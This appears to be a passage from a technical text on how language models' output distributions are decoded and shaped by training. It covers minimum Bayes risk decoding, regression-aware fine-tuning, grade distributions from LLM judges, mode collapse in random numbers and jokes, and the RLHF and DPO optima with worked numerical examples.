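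Eikema and Aziz trained systems with log loss to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. For text like that used in training, the distinct translations in these samples held between 16 and 58 per cent of the probability on average, depending on the languages. For Nepali and Sinhala text of an unfamiliar kind, they held less than 1 per cent. Beam search, the usual approximate search for the mode, extends several likely partial sentences at once. For more than nine in ten of the unfamiliar sentences, its output did not appear among the 1,000 samples. The empty translation, when it appeared at all, appeared only about 1.2 times in 1,000. The samples also matched human translations in length and choice of words better than beam search's output did.

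They then tried minimum Bayes risk decoding. They drew 30 sample translations and chose the one most similar to the others according to METEOR, an automatic measure of translation quality. The average METEOR scores on unfamiliar text were as follows:

| Languages | One random sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 |
| English and Nepali or Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 |

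The results support the diagnosis better than the remedy, minimum Bayes risk decoding. Beam search still did better for German, and slightly better for translation from Nepali and Sinhala into English. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also had an advantage because it chose translations using METEOR, the same metric used to score them.

Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode holds so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is a poor basis for judging a model, but gives different reasons and examines what causes bad modes. How good a mode is depends on how well it agrees with the rest of the distribution, by whatever measure the user cares about, rather than on its probability. If a sentence has 10,000 equally good translations, the most likely one will have a tiny probability and still be good. The 5-star rating has a probability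 of 0.4 but is a poor report under squared error.

When the software compares sampled texts, it usually has to choose one of them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, remove this restriction by converting each text into a simpler object, such as a label, a set or a graph, and computing the best object directly. Suppose a model is asked which oceans border the United States and answers "Pacific and Atlantic", "Atlantic and Arctic" or "Pacific and Arctic", each with probability 1/3. If the loss is the number of oceans wrongly included or left out, the best set contains every ocean that has at least a 1/2 probability of appearing in the model's answer. Each of the three oceans appears with probability 2/3, so the best answer is all three, which the model never gives. Its expected loss is 1, compared with 4/3 for any of the model's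 own answers. Answers computed this way beat those from beam search in question answering, summarisation and translation.

The smallest achievable expected loss also measures uncertainty. For the keyboard review it is 1.4 stars under absolute error. Tomov and colleagues prove that this is a lower limit on the average error of a sampled answer, whatever the true answer is. A rating sampled from the model is off by an average of 2.2 stars if the shopper gave 1 star, 1.4 if the shopper gave 3, and 1.8 if the shopper gave 5. A small value doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, because a model may be confidently wrong. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, try to reduce this risk by averaging expected scores over several trained versions of a model and withholding an answer when even the best expected score is low.

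### Squared error in training

Regression-aware inference can only use the probabilities that training produced, and log loss does not depend on the distance between numbers. Suppose the true rating is 5 stars and two models each give it a probability of 0.4. Model A puts the remaining 0.6 on 4 stars, while model B puts it on 1 star. Both have a log loss of 0.92, but A's mean is 4.4 and B's is 2.6, so their squared errors are 0.36 and 5.76.

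Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, prove that both ways of reading a number from a log-loss model can go wrong. Even if the model matches the true distribution perfectly, its mode may be half the range away from the mean, as it is when the lowest and highest values are equally likely. Taking the mean solves that problem, but a small mismatch between the distributions can still cause a large error if the misplaced probability sits on a distant number. Their remedy, regression-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on the squared error of its mean:

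(y* − Σ p(y | x) · y)²,

where x is the review, y* is the true rating and the sum runs over the possible ratings. The software reads the five probabilities directly, so it doesn't need to sample during training.

They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on each task, using 10,000 examples for each category of Amazon reviews. They also tested a "predictive head", a small add-on that turns the model's internal state into a number without producing text. The table gives root mean squared errors.

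| Task and model size | Log loss, greedy | Log loss, mean | Predictive head | Squared error on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless products, 2B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Wireless products, 9B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Music, 2B | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Music, 9B | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sentence similarity, 2B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Sentence similarity, 9B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

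Changing the training loss helped far more than changing the readout on the wireless reviews, while both changes helped substantially on the music reviews. The predictive head, which also trains on squared error, came close to regression-aware fine-tuning everywhere. The small remaining advantage of regression-aware fine-tuning seems to depend on what the model learned about digits in pretraining. When training started from random parameters, the head did much better than regression-aware fine-tuning on the wireless reviews.

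As with the crowd forecasts, squared error gives the same loss to distributions that share a mean, such as the original probabilities for the keyboard review and a split of 0.45 on 1 star and 0.55 on 5 stars. Lukasik and colleagues use such two-point splits to prove that the model can always reach the correct mean, since some mixture of the lowest and highest ratings gives any value in between. After training with squared error, an accurate mean is no evidence that the individual probabilities are right, and a greedy or sampled rating may be far from that mean.

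Researchers disagree about whether a model should produce numbers as text. Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, designed a predictive head that goes over the model's internal representation of the text several times before giving a number. Across six datasets and four models, its correlation with the true values was about 10 per cent higher than that of regression-aware fine-tuning, the next-best method. *Decoding-based Regression*, however, reports that models trained with ordinary log loss to write out numbers did as well as standard predictive heads, and could also represent a whole distribution, which a head with a single output can't do. Su and Lease accept that log loss can catch up when there is enough training data, but say that few applications have that much. *SPR-RAFT* (2026) keeps the regression-aware approach but trains only a small adapter, for biomedical quantities such as the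 length of a clinical trial.

### Grades that models give to other models

Developers often ask one language model to grade the answers of another, and the grade is usually the most likely token. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this grade with the mean of the grade distribution by checking whether each method preferred the same answer in a pair as human judges did. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without giving explanations, using the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84 to 88 per cent.

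Ties explain much of the difference. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17 per cent of pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. The mean picked the better answer in 72 per cent of those pairs. If a model gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4, both modes are 7 but the means are 7.4 and 6.6. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat the single decoded grade. They then combined the distributions of several grading models, which improved on the strongest single grader in 12 of 16 tests.

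Asking the model to reason in writing before it grades weakens the advantage of the mean. For GPT-4o, it reduced the average standard deviation of the grades from about 0.10 to 0.04 of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that once the model has written out one line of reasoning, its grade reflects only the uncertainty that remains. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing the written reasoning raised accuracy from 72.7 to 79.3 per cent with the mean, but only from 69.6 to 72.2 per cent with the mode.

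Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, found that reasoning could help if training took account of the mean. They applied log loss to the written reasoning and added squared error on the mean of the model's predicted grade distribution. They trained in two stages because a model that learns to grade from GPT-4's reasoning must later grade from its own. The first stage trained a model to write reasoning. In the second, they restarted from the original model and trained it on the first model's reasoning, paired with the original grades. Across four benchmarks, the correlation between a Mistral model's grades and the reference grades averaged 0.650, compared with 0.557 after ordinary fine-tuning. Omitting the second stage lowered the 0.650 average by 0.094. GPT-4 supplied the training grades and at least some of the benchmarks' reference grades, so part of this result measures agreement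 with GPT-4.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, prove that the mean both minimizes expected squared error and maximizes correlation with the true grade. Let μ be the expected true grade given what the grader has read. Any prediction based on the same information has the same covariance with the true grade as with μ. Its correlation with the true grade therefore equals its correlation with μ multiplied by a constant, and is highest when the prediction is μ or an increasing linear function of μ.

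Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning as well. They started from a Mistral model trained with the TRACT method, whose average correlation was 0.632 in their tests. A reward of 1 for the exact grade and 0 otherwise raised it to 0.641, and a reward based on the squared error of the most likely grade raised it to 0.634. With either reward, two pieces of reasoning that both lead to a grade of 5 receive the same reward, even if the model gives that grade a probability of 90 per cent after one and 80 per cent after the other. When the reward combined the squared error of the mean with the log probability of the correct grade, the correlation rose to 0.679. The improvement came entirely from the three benchmarks that differed most from the training data. On the fourth, the correlation fell from 0.939 to 0.932.

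## A random number from a model fine-tuned on selected answers

In 2022 OpenAI offered a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, which it had trained to follow instructions. When people asked it for a random integer between 0 and 100, it kept answering 97. An older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly over the same numbers, with a slight preference for 42. Across different wordings of the request, text-davinci-002's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, and the probability of that choice ranged from about 10 to 70 per cent.

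This is an example of mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time although many answers would do. text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF, although many observers blamed RLHF before they learned this. As Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on highly scored answers from models. A human labeller had rated each of these model answers 7 out of 7.

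OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, so a follow-up experiment compared it with the earlier model. On the request that had produced 97, text-davinci-003 showed no such concentration. Across four prompts, the base model for both did not consistently spread its probability more widely than they did.

The comparison showed that a model can collapse without RLHF, and that RLHF need not produce the same collapse. It did not show that RLHF preserves variety, because it used only four prompts and measured only next-token probabilities. Users complained that text-davinci-003 wrote much the same kind of poem whatever they asked for, and that measure could miss this kind of repetition. The comparison also did not rule out that RLHF contributed to the 97s. An OpenAI researcher said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base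 models. One of those earlier models may have favoured 97 first, and fine-tuning on its samples may have reproduced the preference.

### What fine-tuning copies

Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, which teaches a model to give each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the examples. Which summary of a belief the model outputs therefore depends on how people wrote and chose those examples, as in the case of the crowd experts who all wrote "10".

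Suppose everyone who writes examples thinks the answer to some question is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If they all give their best guess, the answer in every example is A. If they each choose at random with these probabilities, the answer is A in 60 per cent of the examples. The table compares the log loss of two models on each kind of example and on an equal mixture of both.

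| How the writers answer | Share of examples saying A | Loss of a 60/40 model | Loss of a model that always says A | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 1.0 | 0.511 | 0 | 0 |
| At random, in proportion | 0.6 | 0.673 | infinite | 0.673 |
| Half of each | 0.8 | 0.592 | infinite | 0.500 |

In the first row, the model learns to say A every time. In the second it learns a 60/40 split, and in the third an 80/20 split, which matches nobody's belief. If writers answered "Probably A", the model would learn to write that every time, with the uncertainty in its words instead of in the variation between its answers.

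When a prompt asks for a random number, any single number is acceptable, but the quality of an example-writer's answers depends on their whole distribution. Writers who roll dice for each example cover the range evenly, while those who pick numbers that feel random reproduce human habits. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) recounts psychological studies in which 28.4 per cent of 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9 chose 7. A model that perfectly matched such answers would give 7 a probability of 0.284, which is far above an even share of 0.1 but far below certainty.

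### How selection sharpens a distribution

Fine-tuning a model on a selection of its own answers can concentrate its distribution further. Suppose the model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, these are also the answers' chances of being right, and raters keep each answer with a probability equal to its chance of being right. They keep A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so A makes up 0.36/0.52, or 69 per cent, of the kept answers. Fine-tuning on these answers trains the model to answer A with probability 0.69 and B with probability 0.31.

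If the developers sample from this new model and select again by the same rule, A makes up 77 per cent of the selected answers and B 23 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and after ten rounds A has 98.9 per cent of the probability. In this example, n rounds of selection have the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(n + 1). This can happen even if the raters make no mistakes, because a perfect checker who keeps only correct answers produces the same shares across many questions of this kind, where A is right 60 per cent of the time.

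Selection makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that raters keep it. If raters keep every number equally often, the distribution over random numbers doesn't change. If they were 10 per cent more likely to keep 97 than any other number, one round would raise its probability from an even share of 0.99 per cent to only 1.09 per cent. It would take 49 such rounds to pass 50 per cent, so a slight preference among raters can't by itself explain the 97s.

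One possible explanation is that the examples contained few requests for random numbers, and the model memorised the answers. Another is that the many questions with one good answer taught it to concentrate its probability in general. Text-davinci-002 gave a much flatter distribution when the prompt looked like a Python session running a random-number function, so it could still produce varied numbers when continuing text, even though it rarely did so when asked for one.

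### Changes beyond sharpening

If tuning only sharpened the distribution, as a lower temperature does, the base model's most likely number would remain the most likely. Ansari tested this by computing probabilities directly instead of drawing samples. For each integer, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model would then stop. Without the stopping probability, the total for "1" would also include answers that begin with "1", such as "17".

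When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned model had a less even output distribution than its base model in all 15 pairs tested. Ansari measured the distance from an even distribution by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For Gemma 3 4B, this distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible. The tuned model gave 17 a probability of 0.9996, although the base model had given it slightly less than 1 in 30. For Qwen3 1.7B, the base model gave 17 the highest probability, 0.178, but the tuned model gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and almost never chose 17.

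The base model's most likely number remained the most likely after tuning in only 3 of the 15 pairs, so sharpening can't fully explain the change. Tuned models also gave low probability to multiples of 10, to which base models had given roughly an even share, and almost none to 1 or 30. This pattern would fit a preference for numbers that look random, although the probabilities alone can't show where that preference came from. The decoding software contributed little, since cutting off the least likely tokens, a common setting, added a median of only 0.035 to the distance from an even distribution.

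Many of these models had also been through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) come closer to isolating it in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, where they asked models to draw answers from five stated distributions, such as 50/50 and 70/30. The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B v0.3, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, had an average distance of 0.45 from the targets, compared with 0.20 for its base model. Supervised fine-tuning also raised the distance for Olmo 2 from 0.236 to 0.321, and later training stages raised it further.

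Jang and colleagues then varied the size of the change that fine-tuning had made to Olmo 2's weights. Adding 125 per cent of that change to the base model increased the distance to 0.410. Extra training alone did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of further tokens, mostly code, without instruction tuning was slightly better at sampling than its base model.

### When more examples bring variety back

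Supervised fine-tuning can also make a repetitive model more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. This probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if answers split 60/40 between A and B, and 1 if the model always answers A. The collision ratio is the model's match probability divided by that of the people it should imitate. The model repeats itself too much if the ratio is above 1 and varies too much if it is below 1.

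Let p be the target distribution and C(p) its matching probability. If developers repeated the fine-tuning many times on fresh examples, the average ratio would be

1 + [variance + ‖b‖² + 2p·b] / C(p),

where the variance measures how much the fitted probabilities change from run to run, and b is the difference between their average and p. The first two terms in the brackets are never negative and push towards repetition. The third can have either sign.

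The ratio can be above or below 1. If the target is 60/40 and a model memorises a single example, it becomes certain of A in 60 per cent of runs and of B in the rest. Its average probabilities match the target, so b is zero, but the variance is 0.48 and the ratio is 1/0.52, or 1.92. If the target is 90/10 and a barely trained model still gives each answer a probability of 0.5 in every run, the variance is zero. The third term outweighs the second, and the ratio is 0.5/0.82, or 0.61.

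Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most √KL(p‖q), where q is the model's distribution. As in the coin example, KL(p‖q) is the model's log loss above the lowest achievable value. The proof treats two independent answers as one draw from a distribution over pairs, which doubles the divergence, and then applies Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance to √(KL/2). If the excess loss is 0.01, the matching probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The excess loss adds up over all the tokens, so for long answers it often reaches 1, and the bound then allows any gap.

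They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. The median ratio of Qwen3.5 2B, which had started closest to 1, rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back towards 1. On programming problems, the models started on both sides of 1, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on programs written by people moved all four towards 1.

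These examples came from many people who gave different answers to the same question, so they resemble the second row of the table above. If each example had been the answer that a panel judged best, the same training would have moved the models towards the narrower distribution of those best answers. A ratio of 1 also doesn't determine which answers the model gives most often, since 60/40 and 40/60 splits have the same matching probability.

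### Training a model to draw at random

Raising the temperature seldom restores an even distribution once a model has collapsed. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of requests for a random integer from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent of cases. On some of their other tasks, the most likely option was more than a million times (e¹⁴) as likely as the next. A 70/30 split between those two options would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

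A more direct remedy is to fine-tune on examples that have the desired distribution. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of acceptable answers and applied log loss to all of them, weighted by their target probabilities. Before this training, Llama 2 13B answered 5 more than 60 per cent of the time when asked for a number from 1 to 10. Training raised the entropy of its answers from 1.07 to 2.29, close to the maximum of 2.30. Training on 200 baby names raised the number of different names in 1,000 answers from 129 to 490, and most of the answers were not among the 200 training names.

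*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* compares two ways of supplying the training target. In the soft version, the training program computes the correct probability of every possible next token. If the model should answer 10, 12 and 20 with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 0.7. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. In the hard version, the program repeatedly draws a number from the target distribution and trains the model on it with ordinary log loss.

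Both versions reduced sampling error by a median factor of two to four across 12 models, on unfamiliar kinds of distribution as well as on new settings of familiar ones. The hard version used about ten times as many training steps, but the two did about equally well with the same number of steps. The hard version's success is good evidence that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can teach randomness if the examples are random.

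Training only on numerical distributions also changed the models' non-numerical answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* reports that, when asked for a random weekday, Qwen3 14B gave Wednesday a probability of 80 per cent before training and about 40 per cent afterwards. The four cities that Gemma 3 27B named most often made up 74 per cent of its answers before training, 15 per cent after the soft version and 24 per cent after the hard one. Many models became worse at arithmetic word problems, perhaps because the training rewarded short answers without reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B's answers to open-ended requests became more varied but less useful.

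### A random string in the prompt

Changing the prompt can also help. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and then calculate their answer from it. For a fair coin, a model can add up the numerical codes of the characters and answer "heads" if the total is even. For a 30/70 coin, it can divide the total by 10 and answer "heads" if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2.

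The method can still work when the string is quite biased. If each character's code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a single character gives a 70/30 split. The sum of two codes is even with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the sum of five with probability 0.495. The method also divides the request into two parts that suit a tuned model better. The model's training included few examples that could have taught it to prefer one meaningless string over another, and the calculation has a single right answer.

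The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, multiplied by 1,000, between the distribution of 100 answers and the target distribution, with and without the string. In the second task, the target probability is 0.36 for one of the nine options and 0.08 for each of the others.

| Source of the answers | 30/70 coin: plain request | 30/70 coin: with string | Nine options: plain request | Nine options: with string |
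|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | – | 13.7 | – |

A model that answers "tails" every time scores 117.3 on the coin. The random number generator does not score zero, because the frequencies in 100 draws rarely match the probabilities exactly. With the string, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, came close to the generator's score on both tasks.

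Jang and colleagues had much less success when they gave GPT-4o a step-by-step sampling procedure. Its average distance from the target fell only from 0.52 to 0.48, because the random number it generated along the way was itself strongly biased. A long string probably works better because it combines many small choices, while their procedure relied on that one number. The model could write out the target distribution almost perfectly, but this was a much easier task because the prompt had stated the distribution.

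On NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended requests, the string raised DeepSeek-R1's average number of distinct answers out of eight from 4.70 to 6.19. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 5.57, with slightly more useful answers overall. Misaki and Akiba found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often failed at the calculation, and that some models used only the first character, which brought the bias back. In its own tests, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* found the string less reliable than fine-tuning. When someone can write down the options and their probabilities, an ordinary random number generator is more accurate than either method and takes less computation. Training and prompting are more useful for requests such as "name a random city", where listing every acceptable answer would be impractical.

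## A joke from a model trained on human preferences

Chatbots tend to tell the same few jokes, even though a request for a joke about coffee has many good answers. *HumorGen* (2026) describes an early test of ChatGPT in which 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes repeated 25 templates. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prints five answers to a request for a joke about cars, all the same pun about a fork in the road.

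Developers usually train such models on judgements of which of two answers is better. If raters like many jokes equally, there is no obvious reason for this training to reduce variety. The usual training objective doesn't require it to, so the repeated jokes need another explanation.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Suppose the reference model tells three coffee jokes, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of joke y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

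J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)].

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, as in the coin example. So the best distribution is π*. Under π*, the odds of C against A are the reference odds multiplied by exp((r(C) − r(A))/β).

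| Rewards | β | Probability of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | any | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| C higher by 0.1 | 1 | 0.490 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| C higher by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.405 |
| C higher by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |

When the rewards are equal, the optimal distribution is the reference distribution, whatever the value of β. When they differ, an optimal model still samples its answer at random, but from a distribution that combines how likely each joke was under the reference distribution with how much raters like it.

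Without the KL penalty, only the average reward counts, so the best model always tells the top-scoring joke, even if it leads by only 0.001. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function and a perfect search for good answers. If several jokes tie for first place, as correct answers do under an automatic check, any mixture of them earns the same average reward, so the objective doesn't favor keeping their original proportions.

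### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference probability is the prior, and exp(r/β) measures how well each answer fits the evidence. Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, so one can set the highest reward to zero, which makes exp(r/β) a probability. If a rater accepted each joke with that probability, then in the third row of the table she would always accept C and would accept A and B 37 per cent of the time each. Among the jokes she accepted, the shares of A, B and C would be 0.372, 0.223 and 0.405, as in the table. The optimum is therefore the result of one round of the selection described in the previous section, with acceptance rates set by the rewards.

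The evidence in this update is that a rater accepted the answer. For a factual question, the updated probability of an answer is the probability that an accepted reply would give it. Whether this matches the probability that the answer is true depends on which answers raters accept.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the training meant to reach it, and either can go wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reading doesn't determine what β should be or explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. In practice, β may matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference.

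### Why DPO has the same target

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* why a model should not just imitate people. If half of all people believe a misconception, the model should know this, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers about the topic. Their method, DPO, aims at the same optimum as RLHF.

It assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also commonly use to fit the rewards in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues replace each reward with the expression derived above, β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. The loss for a pair in which the rater chose a is then

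−log σ(β log [π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β log [π(b)/π_ref(b)]).

This is log loss applied to the raters' choices, with the model's change in probability used in place of the reward. The result is π* if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the comparisons cover all the answers, and training fits them perfectly.

Small preferences can greatly change the result. A reward difference of 0.1 means raters choose C over A only 52.5 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, that difference multiplies the odds of C against A by 2.7.

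The formula can also describe almost any trained model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, note that we can always work backwards from a model's probabilities to a "secret" reward for which they are optimal. A model that tells one joke nearly every time is therefore optimal for some reward, but we can't tell from its output alone whether the raters' judgements reflected that reward or training went wrong.

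### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues blame the judgements. They argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and they call this tendency typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity, which the reference model's log probability approximates. They also include a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref^(α/β), the optimum becomes

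π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

If the jokes are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β).

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. With an α of 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the three jokes' probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.966, 0.032 and 0.002. A mild bias produces this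 change, since raters would choose A over B only 57 per cent of the time.

That calculation probably overstates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If every joke is n tokens long, the average is the total divided by n, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(βn). For jokes of 20 tokens, the exponent is about 1.29 and the probabilities become 0.547, 0.284 and 0.169, so the distribution does not collapse onto one joke. For answers of 200 tokens, the exponent is 1.03. The effect on jokes could be larger if raters respond to how familiar a joke is as a whole, but the HelpSteer estimate doesn't show that they do.

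The evidence for the direction of the bias is better, though not conclusive. Answers with equal correctness ratings can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer answer may also be the more probable one. In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset. Skobelev and colleagues observe that if the bias is real, collecting more judgements of the same kind won't remove it, because a reward model that fits the raters perfectly will reproduce it.

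Typicality bias also can't account for all the lost variety, because some of it disappears before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an openly released model with 70 billion parameters, after each stage of training. They scored variety as 100 per cent minus the average similarity in meaning between poems written for the same prompt. The score fell from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, so about 70 per cent of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model fine-tuned with ordinary log loss. They contain only five different jokes, and four of the ten are about a chicken at a séance.

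Other findings suggest that preference training plays a larger role. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A cliché like that could come directly from the examples, even if no rater preferred it.

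### Collapse that the objective does not call for

Training can also reduce variety by failing to reach the optimal distribution, and the penalised objective does little to prevent this. Suppose the three jokes have equal rewards and β is 0.1. A model that always tells A scores only β log (1/0.5), or 0.069, below the optimum. A reward error of that size corresponds to raters preferring one joke to another 51.7 per cent of the time. The same model would have infinite log loss on examples in the original proportions. The two measures differ because the penalised objective weights its divergence by the trained model's own probabilities, so jokes the model never tells add nothing to the sum.

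DPO has another weakness when the comparisons don't cover every answer. If raters compare only A and B and like them equally, the loss is lowest whenever the ratio of A's probability to B's is 5 to 3, as in the reference model. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92 for A, B and C meet that condition as well as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 do, even though no rater judged C. The probability of a preferred answer can therefore fall during training as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

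In an experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), some preferred answers became less likely during the first pass through the data, and 99.63 per cent of these kept losing probability in each of the next three passes. A modified loss reduced this figure to 4.21 per cent. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single DPO step can move the lost probability to other answers that were already likely, including ones raters did not prefer.

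In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme failure. They trained Llama 2 7B to rank four answers by their average log probability per token. On new examples, the model put the best answer first 99.5 per cent of the time. But when it generated text, almost every sample degenerated into repeating the meaningless token "textt". The same training made 14 of 17 base models collapse, most onto a single token and the others onto forms of one word.

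This happened because training had added nearly the same vector to the models' final hidden state at every position, in both preferred and rejected answers. The final hidden state is the list of numbers from which a model computes a score for each possible next token. In four collapsed models, the shared vector lowered the log probability of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by no more than 2.7. The ranking loss depends only on differences, so it did little to limit the vector's growth. The vector also raised the score of one token, and once that rise exceeded the lead of the base model's usual choice, the model output that token instead.

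To test this explanation, Li and colleagues added the vector to an untrained copy of the base model. This produced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. When they subtracted half of the vector's effect from the collapsed Llama 2, the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts fell from 100 per cent to zero.

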